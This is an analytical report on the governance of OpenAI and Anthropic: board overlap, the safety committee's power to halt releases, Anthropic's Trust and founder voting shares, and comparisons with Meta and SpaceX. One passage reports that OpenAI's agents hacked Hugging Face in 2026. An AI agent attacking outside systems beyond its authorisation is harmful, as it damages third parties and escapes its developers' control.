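OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards so that its mission and its commercial success "advance together", and "to avoid fragmented governance". One argument for this is that shared directors hear the same reports as the rest of OpenAI Group's board. Directors who sat only on the Foundation's board would know less about the business, and the directors of 2023 already knew too little about what Altman was doing. Shared directors can also act quickly, because one board doesn't have to explain the problem to the other.

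The argument against the overlap between the two boards is that the Foundation is supposed to replace OpenAI Group's directors if they fail, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be judging themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She also thought the settlement with the attorneys general gave stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

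Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow the nonprofit's values. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but it was reversed after five days, so it is weak evidence against Weissman's claim.

The Foundation's finances give its directors another reason to be cautious about dismissing Altman. At the end of 2025, it held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If dismissing Altman cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its shares alone, more than 300 times the roughly $41 million it made in grants in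 2025. Such a loss could also harm the nonprofit's mission, so directors who considered it would not necessarily be betraying the public.

The Foundation is also short of people who could inform its directors independently of the company. It began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by the middle of the year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

The attorneys general required a small reduction in the overlap between the two boards. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year of the restructuring. Kolter and Christiano meet this requirement. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board by the same deadline. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum.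 If "current" means a director in October 2025, one of the other directors should have left OpenAI Group's board by October 28, 2026, but Stokel-Walker, writing three weeks after that date, mentions only Kolter and Christiano as serving on the Foundation's board alone. Bonta's office may read "current" differently, and nobody has reported a dispute about it.

The difference could matter in a close vote. If one director left OpenAI Group's board but stayed on the Foundation's, the Group board would have eight members and three people would sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation could then overrule a slightly larger majority in Altman's favour on the Group board.

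### When only the mission counts

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance competing interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions they obtained. According to the comparison it published after the restructuring, OpenAI's first proposal would at best have required directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

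The rule could help directors who want to dismiss a chief executive over safety. Suppose they learn that Altman released a model without a required review, and their advisers expect his departure to cost shareholders $100 billion. The ordinary rule would require them to weigh that loss, but OpenAI's charter would require them to ignore it unless losing the money would damage the mission, for example by leaving less careful companies in the lead. That exception is broad, because almost any large loss could be described as a setback for the mission.

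It is also unclear when a dismissal counts as a safety issue, and the memorandum does not mention dismissals. In 2023 the directors complained that Altman had misinformed them about safety approvals, yet WilmerHale concluded that their decision to dismiss him did not arise from concerns about product safety. Directors in the same position today would need to decide, and record, whether they were acting because of safety or a loss of trust, because that would determine whether they could consider the financial damage.

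### Stopping a release without dismissing anyone

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board chaired by Kolter, gives the Foundation a way to overrule Altman without dismissing him. It can require OpenAI to add safeguards to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designated alternative still makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports, and the committee can intervene.

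California's memorandum describes the committee's power as "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. A contract between the company and the Foundation must set out this power. The memorandum's wording suggests that a release needs the committee's consent. If a release instead goes ahead unless the committee objects, the committee has to notice a problem in time. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require it to publish the text. The strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and it does not specify whether the committee could stop OpenAI from using a model internally.

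A halt is much less disruptive than a dismissal. Employees might resent a month's delay, but few would resign over it, and the directors would not need a new chief executive or an explanation for investors. A committee with this power can therefore act on weaker evidence than a board considering dismissal.

The committee judges models partly on what managers tell it, so a chief executive could defeat its oversight by misreporting the results of a review. Helen Toner said Altman did something close to this with an earlier safety committee in 2022. If he defied a halt, the directors' remaining remedy inside the company would be to dismiss him.

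Kolter's position is designed to reduce these problems. He can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all meetings of its board and committees. He also receives everything its directors receive, including any additional safety information, though much of what they receive comes from Altman's staff.

No public record shows that the committee has ever halted a release. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter would not say whether it had, citing the confidentiality of its work, according to Fortune (2025). He said the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The committee may often obtain changes in private, or it may never do so. An annual count of the releases it had delayed or changed, without details, would show the public which is true and reveal little that competitors could use.

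### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

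His views are unusually stark for a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he described these figures as rough personal beliefs. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He also wrote that he did not mean his joining the board as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside.

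Like Kolter, Christiano sits on the committee but not on OpenAI Group's board, and he has the technical knowledge to question the company's managers. The committee had four members in November 2025, and the three besides Kolter were also on OpenAI Group's board. If all three have stayed, they hold three of the five votes and can outvote Kolter and Christiano.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

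In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three then published an open letter to the directors, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups.

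The fired safety researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. They warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also wrote that they had dealt with outside organisations "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups.

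OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there had been "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said they agreed with the letter on monitoring and were finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI has published neither the investigation nor the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

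The dispute matters to the board because staff like these are one of the directors' few sources of information besides Altman and his senior managers. OpenAI's whistleblower hotline is meant to protect that source, but people who think a colleague was fired for talking to outsiders may not trust it. Even if the dismissals were justified, the directors have reason to find out whether employees think so. The published reply came from the company's managers. A statement from Kolter's committee, based on its own review of the evidence, would have carried more weight with the people the letter describes as afraid.

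### What the attorneys general can enforce

Neither attorney general can dismiss Altman or appoint a director, but they can enforce the conditions OpenAI accepted. California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In Delaware, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arose, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

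The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control at OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission or a significant reduction in the rights of its Class N shares. The notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected to a change would have to persuade a judge to stop it, possibly within three weeks.

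The attorney general's office also meets members of a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior managers of OpenAI Group every quarter. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

These conditions protect the Foundation's right to choose directors much better than they protect directors who use their power to dismiss the chief executive. If the Foundation tried to hand that right to investors, the attorneys general would hear about it beforehand and could sue. If the directors dismissed Altman and then reinstated him under pressure from employees, as in 2023, they probably wouldn't violate any of the conditions. An attorney general could still ask a court to decide whether they had breached their duty to the mission, but judges rarely overturn a board's choice of chief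 executive.

### A public listing

OpenAI has not yet listed on the stock market, so the Foundation's rights are unchanged. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI*). Because the filing is confidential, the public can't yet see whether OpenAI proposes to alter those rights. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). On December 5, the Turkish broadcaster NTV reported that OpenAI had still not set a date (*Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat*, 2026).

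A stock market listing would not give new shareholders a vote on who becomes a director unless the Foundation agreed. OpenAI Group would probably be a controlled company, which stock exchanges exempt from some rules on board independence, but California's memorandum already requires a majority of independent directors. OpenAI Group's board decides who counts as independent. A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose, since owning $2 million of stock would be enough.

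The board has been preparing for a possible stock market listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to it. NTV reported that in early December Brockman told staff that going public would bring closer scrutiny of the company's business results, and that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months. OpenAI was then about 20% short of its internal revenue target for the quarter. A disappointing year would normally make a chief executive easier to dismiss, but directors about to sell shares to the public have a strong reason to avoid a change of leadership until the sale is over.

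## Who can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive: the trust, the founders and the board

Only Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but two groups choose its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, chooses three by itself. Amodei and his six co-founders have enough votes to choose another three. The seventh needs the support of both the Trust and a board committee that includes Amodei's sister, and could easily have the deciding vote on whether to dismiss him.

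Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published these rules in its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and later revised the document. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after an $81.3 billion offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

### Two single shares

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Two of them, Class T and Class F, consist of one share each, and neither share gives its holder any of the company's profits or assets.

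The Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often described as a co-founder, is not a member. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions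 as the public's.

Public investors hold Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which have votes on only a few matters.

The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. The holdings that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed from the revised prospectus total about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and unvested stock, or roughly 10% of the company. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and keep a vote. If all seven did so, they would have 50.1% of the votes with about 0.2% of the stock.

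Anthropic added the founders' share late in its preparations for the listing. The first of its seven draft prospectuses did not include one, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In September 2026 the company asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. Without the founders' share, ordinary shareholders would have elected the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

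At Meta and SpaceX, one founder holds the controlling votes. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has one vote of seven in Founder LLC, and four of the others could use the Class F share to vote him off the board. A split may be unlikely, because The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the founders as a close-knit group that has stayed united since leaving OpenAI in 2020.

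### The seventh seat

Most accounts of the prospectus credit the Trust with choosing four of the seven directors. The fourth seat has a condition attached, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a condensed version of an Associated Press report:

| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | The Trust |
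| Three | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by Founder LLC | The same shareholders |
| One | The Trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | The Trust, if the nominating committee consents |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee, according to Head Topics. In that case, neither the Trust nor the founders could put a loyalist in the seventh seat without the other's agreement. The condition also prevents either side from removing that director for siding with the other.

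Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees. Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because one holder, the Trust, can elect a majority of its board. It uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Who controls powerful AI?* Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

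The exemption matters more at Anthropic because the committee can affect whether the Trust has three reliable seats or four, as well as suggest names for shareholders to vote on. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, works under him as president and also chairs the board that judges his performance. If independent directors outnumbered her on the committee and voted separately from the founders, the Trust's hold on the fourth seat would be much stronger.

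The three directors chosen by the Trust alone appear to be Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell, who had served in the first Trump administration, joined the board in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). The directors elected by shareholders appear to be the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

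### Who the trustees are and what they know

The Trust should have five trustees but currently has four. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

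Anthropic's board, which included founders, chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Anthropic said at the time that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only Shah remains of the original five. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's performance, so they can support a decision that lowers the share price without losing money. Most of the people who pressed OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman did have a financial stake in OpenAI. But, like the members of a self-perpetuating nonprofit board, the trustees answer to no voters and have to decide among themselves when a trustee is doing a poor job.

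The trustees also know less about the company than its directors do. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Class T share entitles the Trust to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That would clearly cover a merger, but the Trust might get no notice if a chief executive misled the board about a safety review, so the trustees would have to hear about it from a director or an employee. Zico Kolter has much better access at OpenAI, where he receives whatever the operating company's directors receive.

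The trustees could ask the directors they choose to brief them regularly, but those directors owe their duties to Anthropic and may have to keep some of its information confidential. A written right to see the board's papers would be more dependable than informal briefings.

### A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei

The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. Soon after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus did not change this. The Trust can only choose directors, who may then decide to dismiss him.

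If some directors came to distrust Amodei, as OpenAI's directors came to distrust Altman, Hastings could raise the problem as lead independent director when the independent directors meet without managers. To dismiss him, the directors would need a valid board meeting. Under Delaware's default rules, a quorum on a seven-member board is four, so the three directors whom the Trust chooses alone could not hold one without at least one other director.

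If all seven directors attended, four votes would be enough to dismiss Amodei, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws require more. He and his sister could both vote against dismissal. If both left the meeting because of their conflict of interest, three of the remaining five votes would be enough, but the other directors could not simply order them to leave.

The table assumes that all seven directors vote and that the Amodeis oppose the dismissal. "Third shareholder-elected director" means the one who is not an Amodei.

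| Directors who vote to dismiss | Vote | Could the founders reverse the result by replacing a director? |
|---|---:|---|
| The Trust's three | 3–4 | He stays in office |
| The Trust's three and the seventh director | 4–3 | No |
| The Trust's three and the third shareholder-elected director | 4–3 | Yes |
| Two of the Trust's three, the seventh director and the third shareholder-elected director | 4–3 | Yes |

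In the last two cases, the founders could use their 50.1% to replace the third shareholder-elected director with a supporter of Amodei. That would turn a 4–3 vote against him into a 4–3 vote to reinstate him. They might have to wait for a shareholder meeting, unless the charter allows shareholders to act in writing between meetings. The dismissal would survive the replacement only if the seventh director and all three of the Trust's directors supported it.

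An empty board seat would also help Amodei, because a motion to dismiss him would fail if six directors split three to three. One seat was vacant after Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, left the board in May 2026.

Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board. Shareholders elect him as a director, so the Trust cannot remove him, and the founders could keep him there. If he stayed, his successor would report to a board that included him, with his sister as chair unless the majority replaced her. OpenAI's directors avoided this in 2023 by also removing Altman from the board.

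The founders could not remove the directors whom the Trust had chosen, and no shareholder vote could directly restore Amodei. But the founders could still threaten to leave and take employees with them, much as OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, nearly seven times as many as OpenAI had in 2023, so a competitor would find it harder to hire them all. Even so, Anthropic might struggle if a few hundred leading researchers left.

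Each founder's stake is worth around $20 billion at the listing price, so the founders would have a lot to lose from a walkout. Employees would also have an interest in ending the dispute quickly. Most holders cannot sell all their shares for 180 days after the listing, though Legal 500 reports that some can sell part of their holdings earlier. If the price fell after a dismissal, employees might lose savings before they could sell. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position when the board dismissed Altman, because their share sale was still pending.

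### Whether he would keep his vote among the founders

Each "continuing" founder has a vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express. If "continuing" means still working for Anthropic, Amodei would lose his vote when he left the company, but if it means still holding enough shares, he could help control 50.1% of the votes after his dismissal. CNA reports that the founders keep their power as long as three of the seven hold a minimum number of shares, which supports the second reading. The final terms may also require employment.

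The difference would matter in a close vote among the founders. With all seven members voting, Amodei would need three others to support him. If he lost his right to vote, he would need four of the remaining six. If those six split three to three, the Class F votes would follow the public's, and ordinary shareholders would in effect elect three directors.

Whether membership of Founder LLC depends on employment or only on shares also affects the balance of power between the founders and the board. Founder LLC loses its special share if it has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for long enough. If members must be employees, a board majority could end the founders' voting control by dismissing five of them, an extraordinary step that the company might not survive in its present form. If membership depends only on shares, even a united board could not take away the founders' votes.

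### If the Trust moved first

If the trustees wanted Amodei dismissed, for example because they had learned that he concealed a serious safety failure, but the three directors they had chosen decided to keep him, the Trust could remove those directors and elect replacements.

The replacements would owe their duties to Anthropic, so they would have to make their own judgment and could not lawfully promise the Trust to vote a certain way regardless of the evidence. Even if they investigated and agreed with the trustees, they would have only three of the seven votes.

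The Trust would need the nominating committee's consent to gain a fourth vote by replacing the seventh director. Founders who supported Amodei would have no reason to give it. The trustees would instead have to persuade the seventh director or the third shareholder-elected director, and the founders could then replace the latter.

The Trust could also lose the element of surprise. Anthropic would have to report the changes within four business days, so investors, employees and Amodei would soon know that the trustees had replaced three directors at once. Managers would be preparing their defence while the new directors were still learning about the company. OpenAI's directors knew much more about Altman when they fired him, and their case still had serious gaps.

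The trustees would do better to act earlier, by choosing directors who are willing to challenge the chief executive and by checking regularly whether they do. If they waited until a crisis to find such people, they would probably be too late.

### Ending the Trust

The founders' strongest response might be to take away the Trust's power. In 2023 Anthropic described the Trust as experimental and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the Trust gained the right to choose more directors, and reports before the listing put it at 85% of shareholders' votes.

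Now that Class F exists, it matters which votes count towards such a threshold. If 85% still applied and the founders' special share counted, they would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 percentage points. That is about 70% of the votes held by Class A shareholders, including the founders' own Class A shares. Public investors could never end the Trust without the founders, because they have at most 49.9% of the votes. If the special share did not count, the founders would have only the votes on their ordinary stock and would need most large investors to agree with them.

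The founders' votes appear to count. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. It is less clear how large a majority they need, and whether the 85% threshold still applies under the new share structure. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would no longer need outside investors' support, which an 85% threshold would have required.

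Employees would vote through their Class E shares. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged the most may care more about the company's purpose than other staff do, but their charities would still benefit from a higher share price, and they may be just as loyal to the founders. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and they also have some legal say over the body that chooses the directors.

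How quickly the founders could act would depend on the procedure. In Delaware companies, the board normally proposes a charter amendment and the shareholders then approve it. If Anthropic had to follow that process, a board majority that supported the Trust could refuse to propose the change. Anthropic's 2023 rules for overriding the trustees might work differently, for example by letting a shareholder vote cancel the Trust's rights automatically.

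The Trust can also be sued if it breaks its own rules. Anthropic set it up as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. The trust agreement therefore lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce its terms. This could stop trustees from enriching themselves, but it could also let the people the Trust is supposed to restrain take it to court.

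The possibility that founders and employees will end the Trust may affect the trustees long before anyone calls a vote. If the trustees force out a popular founder, they could lose the power to choose any directors. They might therefore wait for very strong evidence, or save their power for a more dangerous situation.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Class T share would disappear or pass to someone else. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would set out what the directors should consider, but would not ensure that anyone independent of the founders chose the directors.

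### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' voting control has no time limit and could last for decades. It ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450-day transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders would therefore keep control for about 18 months after their number fell below three.

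Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups of similar size, and each year one group will stand for election to a three-year term. Shareholders would need two annual elections to replace a majority of a seven-member board, even if they could vote on every seat. Companies have used staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers. Most large US companies have moved away from them this century, because electing every director each year lets shareholders respond faster when they dislike the board's decisions.

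At this stage the Trust should have the most power on the board, since no other holder would have a guaranteed majority of general votes. But unless Anthropic's charter preserves the Trust's right to remove its directors at any time, Delaware's rule that directors on staggered boards can be removed only for cause could also slow the trustees down. A chief executive who was not a founder would then be easier to dismiss than Amodei, mainly because they would have no 50.1% bloc behind them.

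### Why Anthropic chose this structure

Anthropic argues that ordinary shareholders would put too much pressure on directors when the company's decisions could affect people far outside it. The Trust is supposed to give directors both the incentive and the accountability to consider those people. In the prospectus, the company justified the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned investors that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relayed a CNBC report.

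The founders also wanted stability. During OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, agreed that stability was a priority but told TheWrap that a similar crisis was possible.

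Israel's confidence makes more sense now than it did in 2023. At OpenAI, investors and employees had to improvise because they had no formal way to challenge the directors. At Anthropic, the founders can control three seats, influence a fourth and, with employees, probably overrule the Trust. A chief executive with the other founders' support would be hard to remove, and might return soon after being dismissed by a narrow vote. That makes a sudden dismissal less likely, even if the directors had good reasons for one.

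There is also a case for having both the Trust and the founders. If the trustees made a serious mistake, the founders could resist them, and if the founders became careless about safety, the Trust's directors could ask difficult questions and vote against them. The arrangement works best when the founders disagree among themselves. Four founders who had lost confidence in Amodei could elect new directors and support the Trust's candidate for the seventh seat, so a dismissal could have the backing of people whom employees already trust, which OpenAI's board largely lacked in 2023.

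### The critics' case

The most basic criticism of the Trust is that nobody knows whether it would act. It has chosen directors but has never publicly removed one or opposed the company's management. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. The trustees did not publicly explain their view of that decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed or objected privately, and cannot use the episode to judge their independence.

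Anthropic also kept the trust agreement private for years after describing the Trust in 2023. Outsiders could not check how easily shareholders could override the trustees, and some critics argued that the Trust might be powerless. The listing has made more of the rules public. It also introduced the founders' share, which weakened the Trust in one important respect, because founders and employees may now be able to overrule it without outside investors' support.

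Some critics worry about who chose the trustees, because founders sat on the board that appointed the first five. Two of those five had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and Anthropic's leaders have been close to it. This concern is weaker now that four of the five have left and the trustees elect their successors. But a group that chooses its own members can keep the outlook of the people who started it, and Shah, the only original trustee left, chairs the trust.

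A separate problem is that none of the four current trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety, though Anthropic says the Trust's membership should include such expertise. Thezvi describes the Trust as looking like a body for good corporate governance, not one for AI safety. Its members have led large institutions and dealt with national security, public health and financial crises, which could help them judge a chief executive. They could hire technical advisers, but would still have to decide whom to believe when those advisers disagreed with Anthropic's researchers.

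Even expert trustees would have trouble measuring whether Anthropic was serving its purpose. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts told the Associated Press the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit conflicts with profit. A chief executive could say that releasing a risky model serves humanity because a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the market. The trustees might doubt this, but they could not disprove it the way an auditor can correct a false profit figure.

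The economist Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of November 18 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement concerned the company's conduct more than its share structure. Under Hart's theory, protection from a takeover should help a company keep its social commitments, and Anthropic has more of that protection than almost any listed company. But the founders, who control the company, could still abandon those commitments themselves. If they did, the Trust could replace three directors but would need a fourth vote to replace the chief executive.

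## How founders' votes limit the board at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of them at SpaceX. Each is also the chief executive, so he can choose the directors who are supposed to judge him. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, need four of their seven votes to use their special share.

Meta's directors could validly dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his voting majority to replace those who had opposed him with directors who could reappoint him. Delaware law, which governs Meta, lets holders of enough votes do this in writing without waiting for a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The dismissal might be reversed within a day. Directors know this, so they have little reason to dismiss him.

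### The arithmetic of ten votes a share

Founders can keep this power after selling most of the company because they hold supervoting shares. Usually, the founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each and the public's Class A shares carry one.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, every one of them Class B, and everyone else owns Class A. For each share in the company, the founder casts 10*f* votes and the others cast 1 − *f*. The founder's fraction of the votes is therefore:

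10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

If each founder share carries ten votes and every other share carries one, a founder with 5% of the shares has 34% of the votes, and one with 25% has 77%. The founder has a majority when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, where *f* is the founder's fraction of all shares, so *f* must exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. If each founder share carries *k* votes, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1).

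Class B shares normally turn into Class A when the holder sells them, so a founder who keeps selling eventually loses control. Issuing new Class A shares also dilutes the founder's votes. A company can avoid that dilution by issuing non-voting shares instead. If a fraction *c* of the shares are non-voting, the founder needs only (1 − *c*)/11 of the company to keep control.

These structures have become much more common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all newly listed companies. The figure for the previous four and a half decades was about 10%, according to data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, reported by Lichtenberg.

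The next table gives the controlling founders' positions, based on the companies' filings from April to June 2026. Each founder's share of the company counts every class of stock.

| Company | Controlling founders | Share of the company | Share of the votes | If the board voted to dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | 13.5% | 60.8% | He could replace the directors and return |
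| SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive | About 46% | 82.3% | He would stay unless Class B holders, mainly himself, agreed |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, neither of them chief executive | 6.2% | 52.7% | The dismissal would stand unless both founders opposed it |

### Meta

On April 1, 2026, Zuckerberg controlled 341.8 million Class B shares, or 99.8% of the class, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends shareholders before their annual meeting. He held 13.5% of Meta's roughly 2.54 billion total shares. The formula gives him 60.9% of the votes, close to the 60.8% that Meta reports. He could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, and still have a majority of the votes.

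Eleven of the twelve directors nominated to Meta's board in 2026 meet the stock exchange's standard for independence, and only independent directors sit on the board's committees. They also meet without managers at each regular board meeting, led by Robert Kimmitt, a former US ambassador. These arrangements help directors compare notes and question Zuckerberg, but give them no way to prevail if he disagrees. Directors can also move quickly from overseeing him to working for him. Dina Powell McCormick resigned from the board in December 2025, and by April she had joined his management team and was helping to run the group responsible for Meta's computing infrastructure.

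Shareholders have repeatedly asked Meta to end the structure. In 2026, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, proposed that Meta move to one vote per share, perhaps over seven years. According to the pension plan, 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. Even if every outside shareholder had voted for it, the proposal would have received only 39.2% of the votes.

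The 88% is an estimate because Meta does not publish voting results by share class. The Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked it to start. In a filing supporting the request, ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, argued that Meta had not identified any material burden. Meta's board opposed the request as unnecessary and said other companies with several share classes rarely publish this information. Publishing the split would make it harder for directors to describe a proposal as unpopular when only Zuckerberg had defeated it, though it would not change any result.

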